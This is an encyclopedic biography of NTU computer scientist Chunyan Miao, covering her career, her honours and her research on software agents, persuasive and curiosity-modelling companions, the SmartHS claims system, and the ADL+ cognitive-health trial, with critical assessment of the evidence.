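# Chunyan Miao: career and research on software agents and AI for ageing

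## Education, posts at NTU and honours

Chunyan Miao, whose name also appears as Miao Chunyan and Miao Chun Yan, is a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. She works on software agents and on artificial intelligence for older people. In 2012 she founded LILY, a centre for research on active ageing, with the University of British Columbia in Canada. A software agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of goals without step-by-step instruction. A simple example is a calendar program that detects a clash in its owner's diary and reschedules an appointment. A multi-agent system consists of several agents, which may include people, that cooperate or compete in one environment. Five colleagues' calendar programs form such a system when they have to agree on a time for a meeting. Chen (2020) notes in *Coping with uncertainties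 in agent cooperation*, an NTU doctoral thesis, that the goals in a multi-agent system may be individual or shared. In the meeting example, each program has the individual goal of keeping its owner's lunch hour free, and all five share the goal of finding a common time.

### Education

Miao earned her PhD at NTU's School of Computer Engineering with the thesis *Dynamic inference agents* (2003). A library catalogue dates it to 2008, but that is when NTU added a digital copy to its repository. The repository record dates the thesis to 2003, and NTU's *Nanyang Alumni Awards 2021* (2021) places her in the PhD class of 2003. The abstract is a single sentence about exploring one type of intelligent agent "from theory to practice", with the type misprinted as "dynamic interference agent".

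Her supervisor was very probably Angela Goh Eck Soong. The catalogue lists Goh as a second contributor to the thesis without stating her role, but NTU puts the supervisor in the same field in the record for Chen's thesis. NTU's website also lists two journal articles that Goh and Miao wrote with other colleagues during Miao's doctoral years, one from 2001 on a "dynamic inference model" for agents and one from 2002 on an agent that models, reasons and makes decisions.

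It is unclear what Miao studied before her doctorate, or where. The fullest account of her training is the author biography in Wang, Lin, Hoi and colleagues (2021), *Learning Structural Representations for Recipe Generation and Food Retrieval*, a paper she co-wrote on generating recipes from photographs of food. The biography lists her NTU doctorate but no bachelor's or master's degree, and gives no dates.

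According to the same biography, Miao was a postdoctoral fellow and instructor in computing at Simon Fraser University in Canada. She also visited Harvard and MIT on a Tan Chin Tuan fellowship to work on a large programme, funded by the US National Science Foundation, on social networks and virtual worlds. *Awards*, her old NTU staff page, dates the fellowship to 2005. She has also held adjunct posts at the Center for Digital Media, which Simon Fraser and the University of British Columbia jointly manage, and is one of its founding faculty members.

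### Posts at NTU

Miao seems to have joined NTU's faculty within about two years of her doctorate. NTU's *Team*, another old staff page, lists two PhD students in her group whose projects began in January 2005, one on interactive storytelling with agents and the other on maps of cause and effect. Students sometimes change supervisors partway, so the date suggests but does not prove that she was on the faculty by then. If she was, she held the Simon Fraser post either briefly after her thesis or while finishing it.

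By about 2009 she was an associate professor and directed the Emerging Research Lab in the School of Computer Engineering. (The staff page with these titles is undated, but the latest prize on it is from 2009.) The lab's purpose was to incubate interdisciplinary projects. A colleague was its founding director from 2005 to 2008, so her term probably began in 2008 or later. Her group already included a research fellow in multi-agent systems and staff working on digital media and cognitive radio (radio equipment that finds free frequencies by itself).

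She had become a full professor by July 2019, though the exact year is unclear. NTU's *Faculty Chair Professorships* (2019), published that month, lists two titles for her. She already headed the School of Computer Science and Engineering (SCSE), the successor to the School of Computer Engineering, as its Chair, though it is unclear when she took up that post. Her new appointment was the President's Chair in Computer Science, a named professorship. NTU's president, Subra Suresh, had announced fifty new named professorships on 26 March 2019, funded by gifts and a matching endowment. He described them as a way to attract and keep outstanding staff at every stage of a career. Six went to SCSE, including two at full-professor level, which went to Miao and Ong Yew Soon, who directed NTU's data science and AI research centre.

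In an interview that NTU published with the announcement, Miao called her field "humanized artificial intelligence". She meant methods that combine human intelligence, artificial intelligence and the analysis of behavioural data, and she said she had applied them mainly to digital learning, ageing, preventive health and city life. A year later, NTU's *Congratulations to Professor Miao Chun Yan* (2020) described her as a pioneer in human-centred AI, the term that has remained in use for AI designed around people's needs.

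Miao was still Chair of SCSE when she became a Fellow of the IEEE, the international engineering association, around the start of 2023. NTU identified her as Chair in its announcement, *Professor Miao Chunyan named IEEE Fellow*. It has since replaced the school with a College of Computing and Data Science (CCDS).

In July 2026 the college's staff directory, NTU's *Faculty at CCDS*, had the following appointments for her:

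- Associate Vice President (Capability Building)
- President's Chair in Computer Science
- Professor in CCDS
- director, co-director or advisory director of six research centres and institutes

The first of these posts is a university one, not a college one. Two other CCDS professors are also associate vice presidents: Cham Tat Jen for AI and the digital economy, and Lam Kwok Yan for strategy and partnerships. The directory entry does not define "capability building" or give the date Miao took on the role.

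The biographical note in the same entry still describes her as Chair of CCDS. This is almost certainly out of date. No such post appears among her appointments, and the dean of the college is Luke Ong, with Guan Cuntai as deputy dean. The note also looks like an older text in which somebody exchanged the school's name for the college's. In 2021 NTU wrote that under Miao's leadership SCSE had "contributed significantly" to the university's high rankings in AI and computer science. The directory has nearly the same sentence, with CCDS where SCSE used to be. Other entries have the same fault: Hui Siu Cheung, for instance, has supposedly worked in the College of Computing and Data Science since 1990, more than thirty years before there was one. So Miao led the school, and she does not now lead the college. Whether she headed the college for a time at its beginning is unclear. (As for the rankings,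 NTU does not set out in either text how it judged her part in them.)

### Honours

The early awards on Miao's NTU staff page are for teaching and educational games as much as for research. Her school gave her a prize for its most popular lecture in 2008. The same year, Microsoft made her a "Distinguished Faculty" member, and she shared a Microsoft award for mobile learning research for a collaborative mathematics game. NTU's research office recognised her work in 2006 and 2007. She also coached a team whose agent took second place in a 2006 international competition on reputation and trust among agents. In 2007, a paper of hers was nominated for the best-paper prize at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main meetings. The page lists nominations and demonstrations to ministers alongside the prizes.

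Miao's most substantial research award is her Investigatorship from Singapore's National Research Foundation (NRF), because it funded a project, "Senior-friendly Persuasive AI Companions for an Aging Population". The scheme funds "ground-breaking, high-risk research" by a small number of principal investigators whose records show they are leaders in their fields. She was one of eight recipients in her year, most of them chemists, biologists and earth scientists. The only other computing researcher was Archan Misra of Singapore Management University.

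Sources differ on the year of the award. NTU gives it as 2018, both in its alumni citation and in its *SCS IT Leaders Awards 2020* (2021). The foundation lists her in its Class of 2019, and the grant number that Wang and colleagues acknowledge also contains the year 2019. The foundation's date is the better one to use. NTU may have counted from the year of selection, but this is a guess.

In September 2020, NTU reported that Miao was on the first "Singapore 100 Women in Tech" list, which recognises women for their influence on the community and on industry. The Singapore Computer Society, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the network SG Women in Tech and the broadcaster Mediacorp produced the list together. The Singapore Computer Society also named her its Professional of the Year for 2020. That award goes to people who use technologies such as AI, cybersecurity or data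 analytics to build something that benefits the community, and NTU connected it with her research in health, ageing, education and digital industry.

Miao helped to run the society that gave her the award. She had sat on its council since 2008, was one of its fellows, edited its *International Journal of Information Technology* and had been elected to its executive committee by the time NTU reported the award in April 2021. The award is therefore weaker evidence of her standing elsewhere than an honour from a body abroad would be, though these ties do not make it undeserved. The same is largely true of the Nanyang Alumni Achievement Award, which NTU gave to its own graduate and serving head of school in November 2021 for her contributions to research and "human talent development". The citation credits her with over 300 research papers and more than 20 best-paper and AI awards, totals that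 the university does not itemise.

She is also a fellow of two Singaporean engineering bodies, the Academy of Engineering Singapore (SAEng) and the Institution of Engineers Singapore. She held both fellowships by September 2020, when NTU mentioned them, but the years of election are unclear. SAEng's roll, *The Fellowship*, confirms the first. In March 2024 SAEng (2024) announced that Miao would represent it on a new working group on AI. The academy had just joined CAETS, the international council of engineering academies, and the seat on the working group came with membership.

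Of Miao's honours, the IEEE fellowship has the clearest threshold. Fellow is the association's highest grade of membership, and each year its board may confer it on no more than 0.1% of voting members. The IEEE has a little over 400,000 members, which puts the ceiling at around 400 people a year. A candidate must already be a Senior Member and must normally have belonged for five years. Miao's election took effect on 1 January 2023, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *44 SPS Members Elevated to Fellow* (2023). The citation credits her with work on "AI technologies for aging-at-home and population health" and on multimodal signal processing, the joint analysis of different kinds of data, such as speech, video and sensor readings. It does not mention software agents, the subject of her thesis and of most of her early papers with Goh.

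## Research on software agents

An agent that acts on somebody's behalf needs a record of what causes what. In much of Miao's early work, that record is a fuzzy cognitive map, a diagram in which each node stands for a concept and each arrow runs from a cause to an effect. Every arrow has a weight between −1 and +1, which is positive if more of the cause brings more of the effect and negative if it brings less. Bart Kosko introduced these maps in 1986, and Miao and her co-authors extended them and built agents that use them.

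### Fuzzy cognitive maps and recommendation

To compute with a map, a program multiplies the value of each cause by the weight of its arrow and adds up the products. It then passes the sum through a function that gives the effect its next value. Miao, Yang and colleagues (2007), in *A cognitive approach for agent-based personalized recommendation*, give a rule equivalent to this one:

next xᵢ = dᵢ( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ )

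Here xⱼ is the current value of concept j, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the arrow from j to i, and dᵢ is the function the designer must choose for concept i. The simplest is a threshold, which gives 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise.

For example, a hypothetical map has two causes, "interest" (weight +0.8) and "high price" (weight −0.6), and one effect, "recommend". If both causes are active, with a value of 1, the sum is +0.2 and the agent recommends the product. For a buyer who minds the price more, the second weight might be −0.9, which makes the sum −0.1, and the agent does not recommend it.

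In Kosko's maps, a concept was either on or off. *Dynamical cognitive network* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2001) allowed each concept its own set of values. Yuan Miao is the paper's first author and Chunyan Miao its fourth. The 2007 agent also uses graded values. In the illustration, a price that is only fairly high could have the value 0.5. Even the price-conscious buyer would then get a recommendation, because 0.8 − 0.45 is +0.35.

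Anybody can see from a fuzzy cognitive map why a result changed, but in the basic method an expert on the subject has to supply the weights. Song, Miao and colleagues (2008) argued in *Fuzzy Cognitive Map Learning Based on Multi-Objective PSO* that weights chosen this way are too subjective to give accurate and reliable results, and they worked on learning the weights from data.

The 2007 agent combines expert knowledge, data and the buyer's preferences. Its test case is used-car sales. The agent starts with an expert's map, in which price, mileage and age lower a buyer's satisfaction while make and model raise it. It then adjusts the map's weights in many small steps to fit records of past sales. Finally, it asks the buyer how much each factor matters. If the answer differs from the learned weight by more than a set margin, the agent uses the buyer's weight instead. The buyer gets two ranked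 lists, one based on the general weights and one on the personal weights. For training, an S-shaped curve replaces the threshold and converts any sum to a degree between 0 and 1, so the agent can rank cars as well as accept or reject them.

Miao and colleagues tested the agent on listings from a Canadian car website. They had no buyer ratings, so they assumed that a car that sold quickly had satisfied its buyer and that one still listed after about a month was unattractive. The agent's output matched this measure in 43 of 59 cases (73%). When the team built some of its prior knowledge into the agent before training, such as the absence of any link from make to mileage, the output matched in 47 cases (80%).

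These results are hard to interpret because the paper does not compare the agent with any other method or state whether the 59 cars were separate from those used in training. The speed of a sale also reflects what buyers in general wanted, so the test applies to the general list and not to the personal list, which was the new part of the idea.

### Agents with explicit goals

Unlike a cognitive map, which can score options, Goal Net lays out which steps to take in which order. This design method comes from Zhiqi Shen's 2003 doctoral thesis at NTU, and Miao helped to develop it further. In *Goal-Oriented Methodology for Agent System Development*, Shen, Miao and colleagues (2006) define a goal as a state that an agent is meant to reach. Transitions connect the goals, and each transition lists tasks that could take the agent from one goal to the next. Goals can follow one another, run in parallel,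 branch into alternatives or be synchronised, and a large goal can contain a net of smaller ones. A running agent repeatedly reads its environment, selects the next goal, selects a task and carries it out.

The paper's example is a system that teaches Java to a company's employees, using courses from three providers. The goal is split into planning a learning path, delivering the courses and assessing the learner. Each part has its own agent, and a fourth agent coordinates them. To choose the next course, the system scores the candidates on price, length and skill level, according to what the learner wants most. It also estimates the probability that a learner already has a skill, and skips the unit if the estimate is above 0.5. With the paper's example settings, somebody who has used Java at work for more than a year gets 0.9 and skips the unit, while somebody with less experience gets 0.4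 and has to take it.

The group also wrote a toolkit, the Multi-Agent Development Environment (MADE), in which a developer draws a goal net on screen and loads it into a blank agent. Shen, Yu and colleagues explain in *Multi-Agent System Development MADE Easy* (2016) that most agent tools required specialised training, which made it hard for experts in other fields to contribute. It is unclear whether MADE solved this problem. In 2006, Shen and colleagues rated their own method "high" for developer friendliness and three rivals lower, but they reported no figures from trials with developers.

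### Agents that model curiosity

Miao's group used Goal Net and fuzzy cognitive maps to build a virtual butterfly to stimulate curiosity in schoolchildren. In *Designing Socially Intelligent Virtual Companions* (2014), Yu, Shen and colleagues placed it in a virtual world where pupils learn how plants transport water and salts. After each activity, the pupil draws a cognitive map of what they now understand, and the program compares it with an expert's map. The program treats a concept missing from the pupil's map as new, and an arrow as surprising if its strength differs from the expert's. It first sorts the strengths into low, medium and high so that small differences do not count.

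In the paper's example, a pupil wrongly believes that saltier soil helps a plant absorb water. When the pupil's avatar comes near a root, the program finds an osmosis activity related to the mistake. It then waits to see whether the pupil starts the activity unprompted, for a time based on the pupil's usual gap between clicks or keystrokes. If the pupil doesn't start, the butterfly asks a question that suggests trying it.

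The group tried the butterfly at a secondary school in Singapore, with pupils at about the level of the North American eighth grade. Thirty-three used the virtual world without the butterfly and 30 used it with the butterfly. On three survey questions about interest, with a scale from 1 to 7, the averages were 4.45 and 5.60, a statistically significant difference. (The paper labels its figures for the spread of answers as variances, but its test statistic comes out right only if they are standard deviations. The result is significant either way.)

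The butterfly may not fully account for the favourable results. The pupils without it recorded their knowledge as "if... then..." rules instead of maps, and they found this format harder to use. Some pupils with the butterfly took it from place to place out of curiosity about what it could do, and that curiosity might wear off. The trial also gives no evidence about learning, because teachers were still marking the final test when the group wrote its paper.

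Wu, Miao and An (2014), in *Modeling Curiosity for Virtual Learning Companions*, took a different approach, in which the companion looks for gaps in its own knowledge and asks the pupil about them. It has three triggers:

- **Novelty:** the companion has no stored knowledge about an object.
- **Surprise:** an action has a different effect from the one the companion predicted.
- **Uncertainty:** several actions are possible and the companion lacks the information to choose between them.

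For example, if osmosis unexpectedly fails, the companion wonders aloud which condition is missing and suggests asking a character called the Sage. The design is based on research suggesting that one learner's curiosity can spread to another. The paper is a two-page summary and reports no trial with pupils.

Miao was still working on curiosity in 2022. *From Psychological Curiosity To Artificial Curiosity* (Sun, Qian and Miao, 2022) surveys methods that give an AI system an internal motive to explore, so that it learns more efficiently. The butterfly, by contrast, was meant to change how a pupil learns.

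### Agents that persuade

Kang, Tan and Miao (2015), in *An adaptive computational model for personalized persuasion*, built a virtual nurse named Florence that encourages older people to exercise and eat well. Florence keeps trying after a refusal, unlike the butterfly, which makes a suggestion and then leaves the pupil alone. The design follows a psychological theory called the elaboration likelihood model. According to this theory, people who are willing and able to think about a message respond to its arguments (the central route), while others respond more to cues such as who else is doing what the message recommends (the peripheral route).

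Florence's program computes a weighted sum of the person's motivation and ability. If the result is above 0.5, it takes the central route, which has five strategies, including logic and evidence. Otherwise, it takes the peripheral route, which has six, including authority, scarcity and the example of other people. Within that route, it picks the strategy with the highest weight that it has not yet tried.

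The person's answer then changes that weight, w. If the person agrees, w changes by α(1 − w) − δw, where α is the learning rate and δ is the decay rate. If the person refuses, only the decay applies, and the program also shifts slightly towards the other route. For example, with invented values of 0.5 for w, 0.2 for α and 0.05 for δ, agreement raises the weight to 0.575 and refusal lowers it to 0.475. In the paper's sample conversation, a woman called Lucy says she is too old to exercise. She agrees to try after Florence mentions a friend who walks a lot and then Queen Elizabeth II's yoga.

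In a pilot study with 26 people aged 56 to 75, Florence persuaded 17 (65%). A second nurse, Abby, persuaded nine (35%) using only the one strategy that participants had said beforehand they preferred. Participants found Florence less frustrating (3.19 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale) and rated it higher for social presence, which includes the warmth of the interaction.

This is doubtful evidence for the value of adapting to the individual. Florence had eleven strategies and Abby had one, so Florence may have done better just because it had more arguments to try. A third nurse using the same eleven in random order would have helped settle this. Kang and colleagues also give no significance test for the difference in persuasion and do not report whether anybody exercised more or ate better afterwards.

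### Allocating work among people

Miao has also studied how agents can divide work among people. Sending every task to the most competent person soon gives that person a long queue. In 2013 Han Yu, Miao and others published a method that weighs competence against workload. It later became part of SmartHS, a system for handling social-insurance claims in China's Shandong province.

Before SmartHS, according to Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2018), officials handling claims passed paper documents from one step to the next. Each official could decide when to send on a batch and whose case to enter first, which left room for favours. SmartHS stores the documents digitally and forwards each case automatically. Every official has a software agent that calculates how many new tasks of each type he or she should take.

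The agent first estimates the official's competence at a type of task as (g + 1) / (g + b + 2), where g is the number of tasks finished on time with a good review from the resident, and b is the number that were late or got a bad review. It then multiplies competence by a constant, which depends on how much work the official can do in a day, and subtracts the number of tasks already waiting. If the result is positive, the official can take more tasks. The agent starts with the type of task that has the best result per unit of effort and continues until the official's day is full.

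For example, an official with eight good results and two bad ones has a competence of 9/12, or 0.75. If the constant is 20, the product is 15. With five tasks waiting, the difference is +10 and the agent accepts more. With 18 waiting, it is −3 and new tasks go to somebody else.

SmartHS went into use in the cities of Dongying, Weihai and Yantai in December 2015. During 2016, 2,000 officials used it for 2.92 million cases. Zheng and colleagues compare its results with those of the previous electronic system:

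| Measure | Previous system | SmartHS |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in a year | 2.20 million | 2.92 million |
| Average time for the ten most requested services | 35 days | 14 days |
| Requests completed within a month | 31% | 67% |
| Longest time to complete a request | 210 days | 100 days |
| Requests filed online or at a kiosk | 28% | 71% |

The three cities also needed 62.5% fewer front-desk staff. The paper's travel figures are less reliable. It reports that residents' travel fell from 12.7 million to 10.1 million kilometres a year, but its averages for each kind of trip imply a fall from about 26 million to 12 million.

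The improvement in speed is large, but it is unclear how much of it came from the agents. Online filing, shared records, standard procedures and automatic forwarding all began at the same time, and the team did not test the system without the allocation method. In a later article, *Addressing the Challenges of Government Service Provision with Artificial Intelligence*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2020) write that SmartHS uses the state of the art in technology "but does not advance it". They credit the improvement to the redesign of the work, which included AI scheduling.

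The 2020 article adds seven similar cities to the comparison, but this does not help much. The average without SmartHS is still exactly 35 days, and there are no separate results for the new cities. The evidence also comes from people with a stake in the system: the first author of both papers is chief executive of Dareway, the company that developed it. (The article's author notes also fill a gap in Miao's biography. She took her bachelor's degree at Shandong University and a master's in engineering at NTU before her doctorate.)

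In 2018 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave SmartHS its award for innovative uses of AI. Miao was one of six recipients, according to *SmartHS*, an awards page of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. According to Shandong University (2024), Dareway won the award for SmartHS again in 2020. The association gives several of these awards a year, including 14 in 2024.

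## LILY and the other research centres she has led

Miao has had a centre for her work on ageing since August 2012, when she became founding director of LILY. Its full name was the Joint NTU-UBC Research Centre of Excellence in Active Living for the Elderly. According to NTU, it set up the centre with the University of British Columbia (UBC), with support from the National Research Foundation (NRF) and Singapore's Interactive Digital Media Programme Office. The NRF money came from a scheme for interactive digital media, which may be one reason why so many of LILY's projects are games.

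By June 2018 Miao led 65 researchers at LILY, according to NTU's *Virtual tool, real impact* (2019), a profile first published in the university's research magazine. NTU has since changed the end of the centre's full name to "Active Living for Healthy Longevity" but kept the acronym. The date of the change is unclear, but LILY's researchers still used the old name in a paper at the end of 2024.

### Games, smart homes and volunteering

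LILY calls its exercise games "silver games". They train the player's body and mind, and software analyses performance over a long period so that carers can act early on a decline. One of the games, Basketball Genius, came out of a partnership with Tan Tock Seng Hospital that began in 2014. Miao told the news site OpenGov Asia in 2017 that the partners had tried it at the hospital and at several community centres. LILY had also installed rehabilitation games in nursing homes.

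Parkinson's disease affects movement, so a change in how somebody plays such games could be an early sign. LILY and a Parkinson's research centre in Canada are developing a platform meant to predict the disease early and offer rehabilitation through games. Another system guides stroke patients through arm and hand exercises. NTU's *Research Focus*, the centre's list of projects, has no figures on how accurately the Parkinson's games detect the disease or how many patients have played them.

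In 2018 LILY was also developing an online platform through which older people could offer their time, skills and knowledge. Miao's team wanted to counter the idea that older people are all frail and in constant need of help. The platform uses crowdsourcing, in which a task goes out to a large pool of people. LILY had already lent similar technology to a community centre that was collecting residents' old photographs and stories on a website to bring the generations together. It is unclear how many people used the skills platform.

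Miao told OpenGov Asia that her team tried different balances between automation and user control in LILY's smart-home projects, and revised the designs after each round with users. Many of the older users had never used an electronic device, so the team made on-screen actions resemble their physical equivalents.

### How ADL+ works

ADL+ combines several of these ideas in one system. ADL stands for "activities of daily living", a clinical term for tasks such as washing and dressing. *ADL+* (Chew, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's seven modules, which older people use partly on their own phones and partly at a local activity centre. Miao is the paper's last author and led the project at NTU.

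The system gathers most of its data in three ways:

- **Household games:** On a tablet, the player carries out everyday tasks in a virtual home, such as cooking, shopping, managing money and taking medicine.
- **Movement games:** A Kinect, a camera that tracks the body, follows the player through two games. One is a version of the Trail-Making Test, a standard test of attention in which people connect marks in the right order. The other is table tennis with a quiz: two balls approach, each with a possible answer, and the player swings at the correct one.
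- **Photographs of meals:** A neural network identifies the food and looks up its nutritional value in a database from Singapore's Health Promotion Board. The team collected 140,000 images of more than 500 dishes so that the program could recognise local food. Users can correct its mistakes.

A predictive model screens for cognitive decline by using a person's game scores and diet to estimate how well their mind is working. It sends the result to the scheduling app, which adapts the person's programme. For example, if someone's scores in the money game fall for several weeks, the model lowers its estimate and the app changes the exercises.

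Chew and colleagues do not report how accurate the model is. They chose their trial participants using conventional tests, and they write that such prediction tools need further study before doctors can rely on them. The trial therefore evaluated ADL+ as a training programme but not as a screening test.

The app recommends a new set of activities each day. These include a phone game with puzzles, word games and questions about memories or current affairs, and a reminder to photograph each meal. The app compares what the user ate with the recommended daily amounts. Two or three times a week it suggests something creative, such as drawing, singing or origami. It also books the user into two sessions a week at the activity centre, partly to get people out of the house.

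NTU wrote in *NTU AI expert honoured with prestigious global award* (2025) that ADL+ can "offer friendly interaction through an AI companion", but gave no further details. None of the seven modules in the trial was a companion. In 2017, LILY was designing a companion program for several devices that was meant to make older people less lonely. The companion in ADL+ may have developed from it.

### The trial of ADL+

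Chew and colleagues recruited 150 people aged 60 or over at nine activity centres in Singapore between September 2019 and December 2020. All had memory complaints, but none had known or suspected dementia. For six months, 75 used ADL+, while the other 75 received printed advice on cognitive health. Everyone took standard tests at the start, after six months and after nine months.

At six months, the average score on all the tests combined had risen by 0.086 standard deviations in the ADL+ group and fallen by 0.087 in the comparison group, a difference of 0.17. The standard deviation measures how widely the participants' scores varied at the start. On a single test, a rise of 0.17 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 57th percentile. This is a small effect, and half of it comes from the comparison group's decline.

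Most of the differences between the groups had disappeared by nine months:

| Measure | Advantage of ADL+ at six months | Advantage at nine months |
|---|---|---|
| All tests combined | 0.17 | Not significant |
| Attention | Significant | Not significant |
| Memory | Significant | Not significant |
| Processing speed | Significant | 0.21 |
| Executive function (such as switching between tasks) | Not significant | Not significant |
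| Brief general test of cognition | Not significant | Not significant |
| Everyday activity (average at start: 28.5) | 1.44 | Not significant |
| Self-rated health (0 to 100) | 4.06 | 5.12 |

The test of whether ADL+ had an effect is the difference between the groups, which was not significant on the brief general test. Chew and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that ADL+ had a significant effect on that test, apparently because only the comparison group got significantly worse.

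The trial's largest weakness is that the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random. COVID-19 restrictions limited how many people could attend a centre, so the researchers assigned them based on each centre's capacity and each person's availability. At the start, the ADL+ group was on average about three years younger (69.7 against 72.6) and had 1.5 more years of education, better cognitive scores and fewer symptoms of depression. The analysis adjusts for these differences, but the groups may have differed in ways that nobody measured.

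Social contact may also explain part of the result. ADL+ users had constant contact with research assistants and centre staff, and regular outings during a pandemic, while the comparison group had leaflets. Practice may also have contributed to the gain in attention, which the researchers measured with the Color Trails Test. That test closely resembles the Trail-Making Test, which ADL+ users had been playing as a game. Such practice does not account for the gains in memory and processing speed, which the researchers measured with different tasks.

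The median user completed all the required activities on 95% of days, though Chew and colleagues warn that this might not happen without staff support. Users gave ADL+ an average of 70.7 out of 100 for ease of use, slightly above the usual benchmark of 68. Some found the games too difficult and others found them too easy, although the system is supposed to adapt to each person.

### NTU's figures for ADL+

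NTU wrote in 2025 that ADL+ had achieved in six months "outcomes equivalent to a two-year traditional cognitive intervention programme". Chew and colleagues did not compare it with any such programme, and there seem to be no other published trial results for ADL+.

NTU may have been referring to FINGER, a two-year randomised trial in Finland that combined diet, exercise, mental training and checks on the heart and blood vessels. Chew and colleagues used a difference of 0.022 from FINGER to calculate how many participants they needed. Their figure of 0.17 is much larger, but the two trials had different participants and comparison groups, so this would not show that the programmes are equivalent. The claim also omits that most of the benefit of ADL+ was gone three months after people stopped using it.

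NTU's other figures are also difficult to connect to the trial:

- **Nine community centres:** These are almost certainly the trial sites, which Chew and colleagues name in their acknowledgements.
- **Over 10,000 seniors:** Only 75 people used ADL+ in the trial. NTU had already given the figure of 10,000 in April 2021, as the number of people that all of LILY's AI technologies for ageing had reached. The 2025 statement gives it for ADL+ alone. It is unclear what counted as reaching somebody. LILY had taken part in more than 30 community events by 2017, so the total may include visitors who tried a game once.
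- **More than S$100 million in industry partnerships:** NTU does not name the partners or explain whether the money was for ADL+ alone. The trial had a public grant from Singapore's Ministry of Health.

NTU's *ADL+*, the project's web page, adds that the toolkit cut consultation time by about 11% per participant. Chew and colleagues do not report this result. The page also gives the comparison group as 77 people, not 75. (It lists a post for Miao that is missing from the college's 2026 directory, Senior Deputy Dean of CCDS, so she was probably the college's second-in-command for a time.)

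A better trial, ADL+ 2.0, is under way. Researchers will assign 12 activity centres at random to one of three groups, according to the protocol by Lim, Yeo and colleagues (2025), *ADL+ 2.0 AI-assisted multidomain digital intervention for prevention of cognitive decline*. People in the first group use the app and attend weekly group sessions, while those in the second use only the app. The third group gets a booklet and a health talk instead, according to the trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *ADL+2.0*. The researchers expect 255 participants.

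This design should show whether the app works without the company of a group, which the first trial could not. But with about four centres in each trial arm, one unusually good or bad centre could affect the result. The trial will not test NTU's claim about a two-year programme, because participants again use ADL+ for six months and none follow a longer programme.

Lim Wee Shiong, a geriatrician at Tan Tock Seng Hospital who co-authored the first trial, leads the new one. LILY is a technology partner, and Miao is not an author of the protocol. The project has national funding from October 2024 to September 2029, according to *ADL+ 2.0*, a project page of Singapore's Geriatric Education and Research Institute (GERI). In July 2026, GERI reported in *World Brain Day 2026* that the study was still testing the system.

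### The SAIL Award

ADL+ won a Super AI Leader (SAIL) Award at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The prize went to the project, although NTU announced it as an award to Miao for her "pioneering work in applying AI to support healthy ageing". The Shanghai newspaper *Xinmin Evening News* (2025) listed the winner as the ADL+ toolkit, entered by LILY and the Alibaba-NTU Singapore Joint Research Institute, which Miao also directs. The conference's brochure, *Super AI Leader Award*, also describes a prize for projects, which companies and research teams may enter.

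SAIL is the conference's highest award. In 2025 it went to five of the 240 entries, 17% of which came from outside China. The other winners included a system of optical links between AI chips and a Tsinghua University researcher's paper on a chip that computes with light.

NTU calls the award one of the highest international honours in AI and names IBM, Amazon Web Services, Tesla and Huawei as past recipients. The brochure's lists for 2020 to 2024 have IBM and Huawei among the winners. Amazon appears only on the longer honour list of about 30 projects a year, and Tesla does not appear at all. (The award began in 2018, so either company could have won in the first two years.)

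The judges consider originality, technical maturity, influence on industry, and social and economic benefits. The award is therefore good evidence that the judges found ADL+ innovative and useful, but it adds little to the clinical evidence.

### The Alibaba institute and ANGEL

The Chinese technology company Alibaba and NTU opened their joint research institute, Alibaba's first outside China, on 28 February 2018. It began with 50 researchers from both organisations and an initial term of five years (Alibaba Group, 2018). Alibaba pays for the institute. At the launch, NTU's president described the company's investment as several million dollars a year and the largest direct funding that NTU had received from a company for a joint institute (*Speech by NTU President Professor Subra Suresh*, 2018).

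Miao, for NTU, and Liu Xiangwen, for Alibaba, led the team that built the partnership and chose its research topics. Miao became the institute's founding director and lead principal investigator. By June 2018 she was working with more than 30 principal investigators from NTU, Australia, Canada and China on new directions for its research.

NTU contributed what Suresh called "Humanised AI", meaning AI with human characteristics such as trust, emotions, persuasiveness and curiosity. Miao has studied persuasion and curiosity with her agents Florence and the butterfly. Alibaba contributed its work on language processing, computer vision and cloud computing. NTU lists the institute's main areas as ageing, everyday life with AI, and transport designed around people. The institute's first five-year term ended in 2023, but it shared the SAIL Award in 2025 and Miao was still its director in July 2026.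 It is unclear who has funded the institute since 2023.

Alibaba and NTU later added a second and larger venture, the Alibaba-NTU Global e-Sustainability CorpLab (ANGEL), which Miao directs. According to a joint NTU and Alibaba Group press release, it is to run for five years with up to 200 scientists and engineers. NRF supports the laboratory with public money under Singapore's national research plan. The release does not state how much NRF, Alibaba and NTU each contribute.

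ANGEL focuses mainly on the environment. Its ten research areas include AI algorithms that use less energy, greener cloud computing and standards for measuring sustainability. One project aims to reduce carbon emissions in supply chains. Ageing remains one of the areas, with research on healthcare tailored to individual older people.

### Other directorships

The July 2026 staff directory gives Miao four further posts at research centres:

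- **WeBank-NTU Joint Research Institute on Fintech:** director. WeBank is a Chinese online bank, and fintech is the use of new technology in financial services.
- **NTU-PKU Joint Research Institute:** director. PKU is Peking University.
- **Centre of AI in Medicine (C-AIM):** co-director.
- **Jinan-NTU Green Technology Research Institute (GreenTRI):** advisory director. Jinan is the capital of Shandong, the province where SmartHS went into use.

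NTU does not state in the directory who funds these four or how much of their work Miao directs herself. The directory does not list LILY among her appointments, although NTU still described her as LILY's leader in August 2025. She may have stepped down since then, or the entry may be incomplete.

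## Collaborators and the 2018 survey of ethics in AI

Miao has written papers with three computing researchers, Zhiqi Shen, Cyril Leung and Han Yu, since at least 2009, and all three later worked with her at LILY. One of their early subjects was trust between agents. For example, a shopping agent that has never dealt with a seller has to rely on reports from other buyers' agents, some of which may be false.

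### Main collaborators

Shen is a senior lecturer and senior research scientist at CCDS. NTU dates these posts to December 2011, when the college was still the School of Computer Engineering. He studied at Peking University and Beijing University of Technology before his NTU doctorate, and he works on software agents, goal-based design and interactive storytelling. He and Miao developed his Goal Net method and used it in the virtual butterfly.

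Leung is an electrical engineer who specialises in wireless communications. He took his doctorate at Stanford in 1976, taught at MIT and joined the University of British Columbia in 1980. He was LILY's deputy director by 2013, according to the author notes in Yu's *Survey of Multi-Agent Trust Management Systems* (2013), which Shen, Leung and Miao co-wrote. His field overlaps with Miao's in cognitive radio. Radios that search for free frequencies can share what they detect, but a radio that is faulty or set up to send false reports may cause errors in the others, so each needs a way to assess which reports are reliable.

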